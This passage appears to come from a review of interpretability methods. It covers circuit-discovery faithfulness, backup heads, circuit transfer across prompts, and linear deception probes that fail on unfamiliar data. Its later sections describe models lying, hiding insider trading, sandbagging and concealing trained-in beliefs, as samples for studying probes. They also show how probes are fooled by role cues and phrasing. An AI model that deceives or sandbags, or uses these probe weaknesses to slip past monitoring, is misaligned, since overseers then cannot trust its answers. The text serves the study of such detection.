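Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the details of the test. The original study of the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the model's lead. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but varied the method: mean or resample ablation, whole heads or individual connections between them, and all positions in the sentence or only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The seven earlier circuit studies they surveyed all used different combinations, so their scores were not comparable.

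Oskin measured the effect of the substitute in one model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Oskin's method identifies the components, typically a few dozen, that contribute most to a prediction. One test replaced everything except those components, and the other replaced only those components.

| Substitute | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed |
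|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33% | 81% |
| Mean | 5% | 74% |
| Resample | 3% | 75% |

The removal test replaces a few dozen of the model's 46,080 components, so the choice of replacement values hardly matters. The other test replaces nearly all of them, so default values stand in for most of the computation. A claim that a behaviour needs certain components is therefore better supported than a claim that those components are enough to produce it.

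Zero ablation can raise the predicted token's logit above its value in the intact model. This makes the circuit look better than it is, though the increase has little to do with the circuit. According to Oskin, most of what this model writes at a position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting. These opposing contributions are about twenty times as large as the net push towards that token. Zero ablation removes them along with everything else the circuit leaves out.

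Oskin also searched directly for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction on their own. The sets had a median of 16 components when zeros replaced the rest, and 18 when a linear estimate of what the rest normally passes along replaced it. Because the search ran separately for each substitute, the results show that small sufficient sets exist in both cases, but they do not show that the same set would work with both.

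Zero ablation can also make a circuit look worse than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in language models with 410 million parameters or more, zeroing the 71% to 95% of connections outside the circuit reduced accuracy to below 0.4%, and attributes this collapse to activations unlike any that the models normally produce. With mean ablation, the circuits kept an accuracy of 14% to 68%, depending on the model. We therefore can't correct for zero ablation by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

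After choosing a type of ablation, researchers still have to choose the reference prompts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up labels from examples in the prompt. Its first reference prompts mixed different pairs of labels. When the researchers matched the reference prompts to the labels under test, one result reversed, and the score of the circuit running alone in a Qwen model fell from +0.49 to −0.28.

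The same paper explains why resampling can be harsher than averaging. Half the time, the other prompt has the opposite answer, so the omitted heads supply evidence for the wrong label. Averaging largely cancels this evidence out. Resampling lowered the circuit's score when the labels were ordinary words like "animal", because many heads outside the circuit also carried evidence about them. It made no such difference when the labels were arbitrary symbols, because only the heads in the circuit could copy those.

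### Components that matter when others fail

Researchers usually leave a component out of a circuit if ablating it barely changes the output. This test can miss a component that matters when a second component does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a two-node network whose circuit matched the network's output on every input but wrongly predicted the effects of interventions.

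In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three reduces the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. One-at-a-time tests therefore underrate both groups, because the backups compensate for missing name movers, and removing the backups changes little while the name movers still work.

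Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

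They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups and compared how much the model and the circuit each lost when the name movers were removed. Adding these heads reduced the difference between the two losses from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. A circuit without backups will fail on any input that disables the name movers, even if the model does not.

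A researcher has to specify which components to remove first for the method to work. The evidence beyond IOI is also weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measurement of compensation in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. On eight other models, adding the selected heads always beat adding random ones, but it beat adding heads with a similar role in only five.

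There is some dispute about whether backups are dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they respond to the main components all the time, and that ablation merely makes this visible. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a near-identical one that had the opposite answer. They describe any replacement value v for a neuron as a dose:

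dose = 2 × (midpoint of the pair − v) / (activation on the partner − activation on this statement)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation alone, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero-ablating the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes the activation past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, so "removing" the neuron strengthens the signal for "false". Mean and resample ablation also give doses that vary from pair to pair and that the experimenter does not control.

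Ahmad and colleagues found that the backups' contribution changed with dose in close to a straight line. If backups switched on only after a failure, it should stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the total range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven favored the correct name more strongly as the signal from the main heads weakened. Gong and colleagues' own figures partly fit this pattern, because their backups already contributed 0.57 to the lead before the removal, and 1.68 after it. The main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer, and two extra doses can't rule out every other smooth curve. On either account, though, ablating one component at a time gives a misleading list of what a circuit needs.

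### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit could pass all of these tests and still reveal little about the task it is named after. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani estimated how much every component affected the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

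They measured consistency as the share of an example's list that the task's circuit contains. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit with the accuracy lost when they removed the other tasks' circuits. They took both measurements with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, then again with individual neurons.

| Components | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, zero ablation | The same, mean ablation |
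|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs barely change from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as removing that task's own circuit. These circuits seem to consist largely of components that every task needs. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Finding the "addition circuit" active on a new prompt would therefore be weak evidence that the model is adding.

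Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. They are specific to their task, but a typical one contains only about 4% of the neurons that matter most on a given example. Running such a circuit by itself would mean using a substitute for the other 96%. Li and Subramani tried dictionary latents in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

A second method of estimating each component's effect produced the same contrast but selected quite different components. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

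The contrast between the two kinds of circuit also held under mean ablation (last column of the table). Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons. But Li and Subramani only removed circuits, and Oskin also got similar results with every substitute in that kind of test. Oskin's results varied from 3% to 33% when running circuits alone, which Li and Subramani did not do.

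## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain others?

Most of the circuit tests described so far used prompts in the same format as the ones the circuit was found on. But a circuit for addition is of little use unless it covers the many ways of asking for a sum. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers find it.

### One average for every connection

Automated methods usually give every connection in the model a score. The researcher pairs each prompt with an altered version that lacks the clue to the answer. In an IOI prompt, for example, a new name replaces the repeated one. The effect s(e, x) of connection e on prompt x is the change in the correct answer's lead when e carries its value from the altered prompt. A large model has around a million connections, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small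 changes. They then average over the n prompts in the dataset:

score(e) = [s(e, x₁) + s(e, x₂) + … + s(e, xₙ)] / n

The connections with the largest scores form the circuit. The others usually take their values from the altered prompt, one of the substitutes compared in the previous section.

Averaging a connection's effect over many prompts can hide a rare mechanism or make two mechanisms look like one. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 prompts by one route and 10 by another, and each connection has an effect of 1 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the rest. Connections on the common route then average 0.9, and those on the rare route average 0.1. A small circuit will leave out the rare route, yet its average faithfulness could still be about 0.9. If the prompts are split evenly between the routes, connections on both average 0.5, so both routes enter the circuit and look like a single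 mechanism.

Averaging across prompts is safe only if the model processes every prompt in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual procedure never checks this and can't return more than one circuit.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used four tasks, which were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which item is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list of names.

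They wrote 32 variants that kept the task but changed the number of items, the sentence form or the vocabulary. One IOI variant replaced names with labels such as "Person X". For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 new prompts from the same variant and from related ones. They compared only pairs of variants that differed in one respect and excluded tasks that a model did badly, which left 136 pairs.

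Rai and colleagues counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored below the other variant's own circuit on that variant's prompts by more than a noise floor. To set each variant's floor, they drew two random resamples of its test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor was the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores, and was typically about 0.06. When comparing two variants, they used the larger floor.

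| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence-completion circuits transferred between prompt sets in all three models. Addition circuits nearly did, even between "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" In two cases they transferred in only one direction, but the loss in the other direction was about 0.03 or less and exceeded the noise floor only because the floor was so low.

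The results for entity binding were very different. In one set of prompts, the Qwen model read a list of eight items in eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.80 on those questions and between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh items. It scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, while the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table gives 0.80.) Testing the first-item circuit on the second to seventh items would have given little warning of its low score on the eighth.

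Circuits transferred poorly between prompts with names and prompts with letter labels, in both directions and in all three models. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, and each circuit appears in several pairs, so the total of 43 in 136 is not a general estimate of how often circuits transfer. The criterion is also lenient in that it penalises only low scores. In the Qwen model, the circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer even though the ideal score is 1.

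In another respect, the criterion may be too strict. The noise floor accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits from separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, close to the typical 0.55 for pairs that failed in only one direction. Some of those failures may therefore reflect a poor circuit rather than a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

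### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also mixed tasks deliberately. They found one circuit on addition prompts, one on entity-binding prompts and one on an equal mixture, keeping the total number of prompts the same. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
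| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits put together: 28% of its connections appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. In a model with roughly a million connections, the top 5% is about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for both.

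High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The mixture also does not have to be even. In GPT-2, when IOI prompts made up only 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found on the mixture reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score.

Rai and colleagues found the effect in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with their main scoring method, and in seven of the nine they tested with a cruder method. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging can evidently drop a mechanism as well as merge two.

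Researchers may be combining several mechanisms in one circuit without knowing it. They mostly thought that, in entity binding, models retrieve an item by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two further mechanisms. One finds the group containing the thing named in the question and returns that thing's partner, and the other follows a pointer directly to the item. If a model uses all three, a circuit averaged over ordinary entity-binding prompts could combine them, as the mixed circuit does.

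### Grouping the prompts first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They score every connection on each prompt separately and keep the connections that account for 99% of the total. They then compress each prompt's list to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with k-means, and find a separate circuit for each cluster.

On mixtures of different tasks, the clustering method had no task labels, but every cluster it formed in all three models contained prompts from only one task. It also separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

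Within a task, the researchers also had to supply the correct number of clusters. The automatic rule typically produced ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. The approach also assumes that the per-prompt scores reflect how the model works.

It is still unclear how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. Choosing the nearest cluster would always give an assignment, even if the model handles the prompt in a way that no cluster represents. Clustering also can't recover a mechanism that no prompt in the dataset triggers.

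Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) suggest in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this last limit may be severe. They scored connections separately for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They also found different circuits for different templates in two other tasks and in a second small model.

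A task can be phrased in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for it may be unattainable, and that nobody can reliably predict what steering a circuit will do on an unseen template. They hoped that training a model to use fewer connections would push it towards one circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that it did.

### Errors in both directions

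A low overlap between circuits does not always mean that the model has switched to different components. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known IOI circuit on prompts it should not be able to solve. The circuit's discoverers described it as an algorithm that finds the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one. In "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna was happy. Tom gave a ball to", both names occur twice, so the algorithm would have no name left to output. GPT-2 still prefers the correct name about 89% of the time.

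The circuit did even better than the model:

| Times the correct name appears | Model's average lead | Circuit's average lead | Circuit's lead ÷ model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Extra mentions of the correct name disrupt the model but hardly affect the circuit, because of mean ablation. Some heads detect repeated names, and on the original prompts only the second mention of the giver's name (Tom) mattered to them. The circuit therefore kept the path from that word and replaced the paths from all the others with averages. On the new prompts, the circuit can detect only Tom as a repeat, so it suppresses Tom and outputs Anna. In the full model, one of the heads that suppress repeated names divides its attention between Tom and the second Anna.

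When Nainani and colleagues found new circuits for these prompts, the circuits contained every head in the original and added only some connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections with the original was 92% when the prompt mentioned the correct name twice and 85% when it mentioned it three times. So the list of heads transferred well, even though the original circuit's predictions did not.

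In an earlier and more controlled experiment on brackets, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed that the error can go in either direction. They simplified what one component does, whereas a circuit identifies which components matter. The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer's head has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and attends most to the positions that match best.

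Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

- **Projection** kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** replaced each key or query with the centre of its cluster, computed from the same strings.
- **One-hot attention** put all the attention on the best-matching position. It required no data.

The training set had 200,000 strings. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, whatever their type, so "([]){}" and "{()}[]" have the same structure. One test set used structures from the training set with different bracket types. Another used new structures nested no deeper than those in the training set. The researchers divided this set into short and long strings because the familiar structures were all short. A third test set had strings nested more than ten levels deep, which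 was the limit in training.

As the first section described, projection onto four dimensions preserved the model's predictions on familiar structures but not on new ones. Clustering had the same problem. Both methods seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered on new strings.

One-hot attention did slightly better than the original model on the deeper strings, where the original was right about 75% of the time, and matched it on all the other test sets. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still gave too much to others, and one-hot attention removed this weakness. More training strings would not have corrected this difference between the two, because one-hot attention was not fitted to any.

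Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then used projection to simplify one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But agreement did not noticeably fall on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next. Deeper nesting had broken the surrogates of the bracket model, so it may be hard to predict which shifts in the input matter.

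Agreement dropped most when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single head reduced agreement on the characters in these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. That head seemed to copy whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Agreement fell less on spaces and keywords, perhaps because predicting them depends more on nearby characters. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues did not test simplifying many heads at once.

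### Is a circuit only meant to explain its own task?

These failures don't count against a study that states its prompts and limits its conclusions to them. For example, the first-item circuit's score of 0.27 on eighth-item questions would not matter if researchers offered the circuit only as an account of the prompts it came from.

Researchers sometimes cite a circuit as the explanation of a task without limiting the claim to the kind of prompts it was found on. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have "successfully identified and described circuits for tasks like indirect object identification", without mentioning a sentence format. One sentence is weak evidence about a whole field, but Wu and colleagues list six earlier studies that assume one circuit performs a given task. Li and Subramani describe three studies that interpret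 shared components as a sign that tasks share an algorithm. One of these found that 78% of the heads in a circuit for indirect object identification also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Inferring a shared algorithm from this overlap requires the circuits to represent the tasks, not just the prompts in the two datasets.

The defence is also weaker for circuits that come with an algorithm. "Output the name that occurs only once" implies a prediction for any sentence containing names, so Nainani and colleagues could test it on new sentences, and its failure there counts against it. Restricting the claim to one sentence format makes it safer, but it then explains much less. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that statements such as "this circuit computes a function" are causal claims, whose meaning depends on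 exactly what quantity the researcher measured and which interventions they used to measure it.

Practice may be changing. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes six kinds of evaluation. One checks whether a circuit from one task still has predictive value on a related task without a new search. (Proofs that a circuit stays valid over a range of inputs are a matter for a later section.)

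### Circuits for single prompts

Some researchers avoid averaging by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this from a single run of the model, without altered prompts. They start with the heads that directly affect the answer. To find which earlier components made each head attend to a particular word, they remove contributions from the calculation until the attention falls below a threshold. They then repeat this for those earlier components.

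When IOI prompts were grouped by the similarity of their circuits, the groups in GPT-2 differed by which name came first, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups differed mainly by wording. A researcher can't tell from the prompts alone which differences between them will change a model's circuit.

In GPT-2, the same name mover head was active whichever name came first, but it received different information. When the recipient's name came second, several earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient's name came first, the signals were more general cues about repeated structure. The heads can therefore stay the same while the connections and the information they carry change, which helps reconcile the findings of Nainani and colleagues with those of Wu and colleagues.

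Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their groups don't cover its errors. Their method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its signal. The signal descriptions are uncertain too, fitting better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

Averaging cancels noise, a benefit that single-prompt methods lose. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) applied the standard gradient method to individual IOI prompts. With 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections, the resulting circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with roughly 65% for a circuit averaged over the dataset.

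Wu and Barez also replaced the usual faithfulness score, which is unstable on single prompts, with one that penalises overshooting:

score = 1 − |model's result − circuit's result| / |model's result − model's result on the altered prompt|

Negative values count as zero. A circuit scores 1 only if it matches the model exactly, so one that outperforms the model loses points.

A circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked on a prompt where the prompt's own circuit failed. One method therefore generates nine paraphrases of a prompt, finds a circuit for the prompt and each paraphrase, and keeps the one that scores best on the original prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of a small Llama model's connections reached an average score of 0.6. The standard method needed 51.7% of the connections to do as well.

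Some of this improvement may be luck, because the same prompt is used both to choose the best candidate and to evaluate it. With ten candidates and only one number to match, one may come close by accident. Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence that luck is not the whole explanation. For one IOI prompt, they compared the circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases with a circuit averaged over the dataset. Each circuit had 500 connections, 66 of which appeared in all of them.

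Switching off gender-related dictionary latents in the circuits also reduced gender bias in GPT-2. Over 32 sentences, the bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits when the latents came from the best-scoring circuits, compared with 0.23 when they came from the worst-scoring ones. Higher-scoring circuits therefore seem to identify parts of the model that matter more for a given prompt.

A single-prompt circuit covers only the prompt it was found on, so each new prompt requires a new search. Both methods also have to run the model on a prompt before they can produce a circuit for it. They can therefore help explain an answer the model has given, but they can't predict what it will do with a prompt nobody has run.

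## What does a probe report on activations unlike its training data?

Unlike a single-prompt circuit, a probe needs no new search when a new prompt arrives. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In a deception probe, a positive score means "deceptive" and a negative one means "honest". A score of zero becomes 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The probe scores every activation, and its scores do not shrink towards zero far from the training data. When b is zero, doubling an activation doubles its score, so a very unusual activation can be classified with very high confidence.

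### Where the weights come from

Training finds the w and b that minimise the errors on labelled examples plus a penalty on large weights:

total = Σ log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one, so the first part is small when the scores have the right signs and are far from zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. The penalty also produces the probe's default behavior on activations unlike its training data.

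If every training activation has the same value along some direction, a nonzero weight on that direction can't help separate the classes but still adds to the penalty. The best weight is therefore zero, so by default the probe's output doesn't depend on that direction.

If two directions always moved together in the training data, only the sum of their weights affects the training scores. Suppose the sum has to be 2. The L2 penalty is 4λ for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2λ for weights of 1 and 1, so training splits the weight equally between them, even if only one direction is related to deception.

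Both defaults appear in a three-dimensional example. Suppose the first axis represents deception and the second represents a cue that happened to accompany it in training, such as a flat denial. The third represents something that never varied in training. The deceptive training examples are at (1, 1, 0) and the honest ones at (−1, −1, 0). Training then gives b = 0 and weights (c, c, 0), where c > 0 depends on λ.

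| New activation | What it represents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | deception with the usual cue | 2c |
| (1, −1, 0) | deception without the cue | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | honesty with the cue | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | another kind of deception, on the third axis | 0 |
| (1, −2, 0) | deception with a strong opposite cue | −c |

The last row shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. If all the deceptive cases in a new dataset were at (1, −2, 0) and all the honest ones at (−1, 2, 0), every honest case would score higher than every deceptive one, and the AUROC would be 0.

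The cue can also get more than half of the weight. If the training examples had been at (1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), the second weight would be twice the first, and the cue would supply four-fifths of each training score.

Real activations often have far more dimensions than the training set has examples. The weights of a probe trained this way are a weighted sum of the training activations, so with 231 examples and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, at least 3,865 independent directions get a weight of zero.

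### Missing information or misplaced weight?

A probe might fail on new data because the signal lies in a direction that never varied in training, or because the probe relies on cues that no longer accompany the label. An experiment in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) helps distinguish these causes.

One probe was trained on 231 responses in which Llama-3.1-8B played a role that gave it a chance to lie, then tested on three other datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of inside information in a report (AUROC 0.706). In the second, it has already hidden this and must say whether it used any inside information (AUROC 0.874). In the third, sandbagging, instructions tell it to do badly on some tasks on purpose (AUROC 0.606).

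Next, they took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, known as principal components. Probes trained on the test datasets, but restricted to these directions, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Most of the information was therefore in directions that had varied in the original training data, but the role-play probe had weighted them badly.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components that would transfer. They used labels from the test datasets to choose the components, but only role-play data to set the weights. With about 15 components, the probe reached 0.929 on the reports, and with about 14 it reached 0.832 on sandbagging. Of the original probe's 15 most heavily weighted components, the search selected only one for the reports, one for sandbagging and none for the confirmations.

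A developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such labels, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components by description. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details got a 6, the highest rating. One that mainly contrasted medical leave with project updates got a 3.

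Keeping the 19 components that got a 6 in two separate runs raised the AUROC on the reports from 0.706 to 0.881. On sandbagging, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The 19 components with the most variance did worse on both.

Selecting by description sets a direction's weight to zero because of what the direction seems to mean, even if it varied in training and helped separate the classes there. Such judgements can be wrong. For example, the search with test labels had selected the medical-leave component for both the reports and sandbagging. The experiment covers only one model and one source dataset, and the confirmations left little room for improvement. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the components to check that they play the role described.

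### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Since the contrast in the training data determines a probe's weights, developers could choose that contrast to suit the threat they expect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Each training pair used the same factual statement after two different instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They had instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

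| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest/deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation samples | 0.721 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so matching closed only about a third of the gap. Even that figure is optimistic, because the best of 16 probes was picked after seeing the results and may have scored highest partly by luck. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

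They also generated examples of each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matched probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the three best probes for only eight. Matching therefore helps somewhat when developers know which kind of deception to expect.

Across 2,000 probes, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. This is expected because the same facts appear in both classes and so can't help separate them, which leaves the instruction as the only systematic difference.

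The generic probe had an AUROC of just 0.374 on a dataset where models lie under pressure. In one example, the model was instructed to protect Boeing's reputation, even by omitting information, but it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role requires it to lie.

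### Obedience instead of truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. In one of its tests, the prompt contains a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine probes based on earlier work had an AUROC below 0.4, and five of those were below 0.11. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

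In the probes' training data, honest answers were generally also obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by adding questions with instructions to answer falsely. They included both the true and the false answer and labelled them by truth. In the three-dimensional example, this means adding deceptive cases at (1, −1, 0) and honest ones at (−1, 1, 0). The cue then no longer helps separate the classes, and its weight falls to zero.

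The new probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test, compared with 0.105 for a very similar probe without the added questions. This is unsurprising because the new probe's training data targeted this cue. A more informative test placed true and false statements after an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The AUROC on that test rose from 0.885 to 0.976.

A larger training set is no substitute for breaking the link. The probe with by far the most training data, nearly 130,000 responses, scored lowest on the brackets test, at 0.032.

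### Phrasing instead of harm

Probes for harmful requests can have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing threatening words, such as "How to kill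 a Python process".

A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets. This shows that the probes could have scored well without detecting harm, though it doesn't prove that they count words. A high score on held-out prompts from the same source is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm rather than particular words and phrases.

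The figures for unfamiliar prompts are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they don't distinguish between two possible faults. The probe may rank harmful and harmless prompts wrongly, or it may rank them well but have its threshold in the wrong place. An AUROC would have shown how much of the collapse came from the ranking.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were safe, and three models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that knowledge. But asking the question changes the activations, so the answers don't prove that the same information was available in the activations the probes read.

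### Lies that come from training

In most of these datasets, the model lies because it was told to or because the situation encourages it. A deployed model with a hidden goal would more likely have acquired that goal in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two cases.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, because it has learned to assume that the user is a woman. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They trained a separate probe on each model, so a change of model can't explain the results below.

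One probe follows a design that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published in 2025, and it uses honest and dishonest instructions like those above. The other reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
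|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
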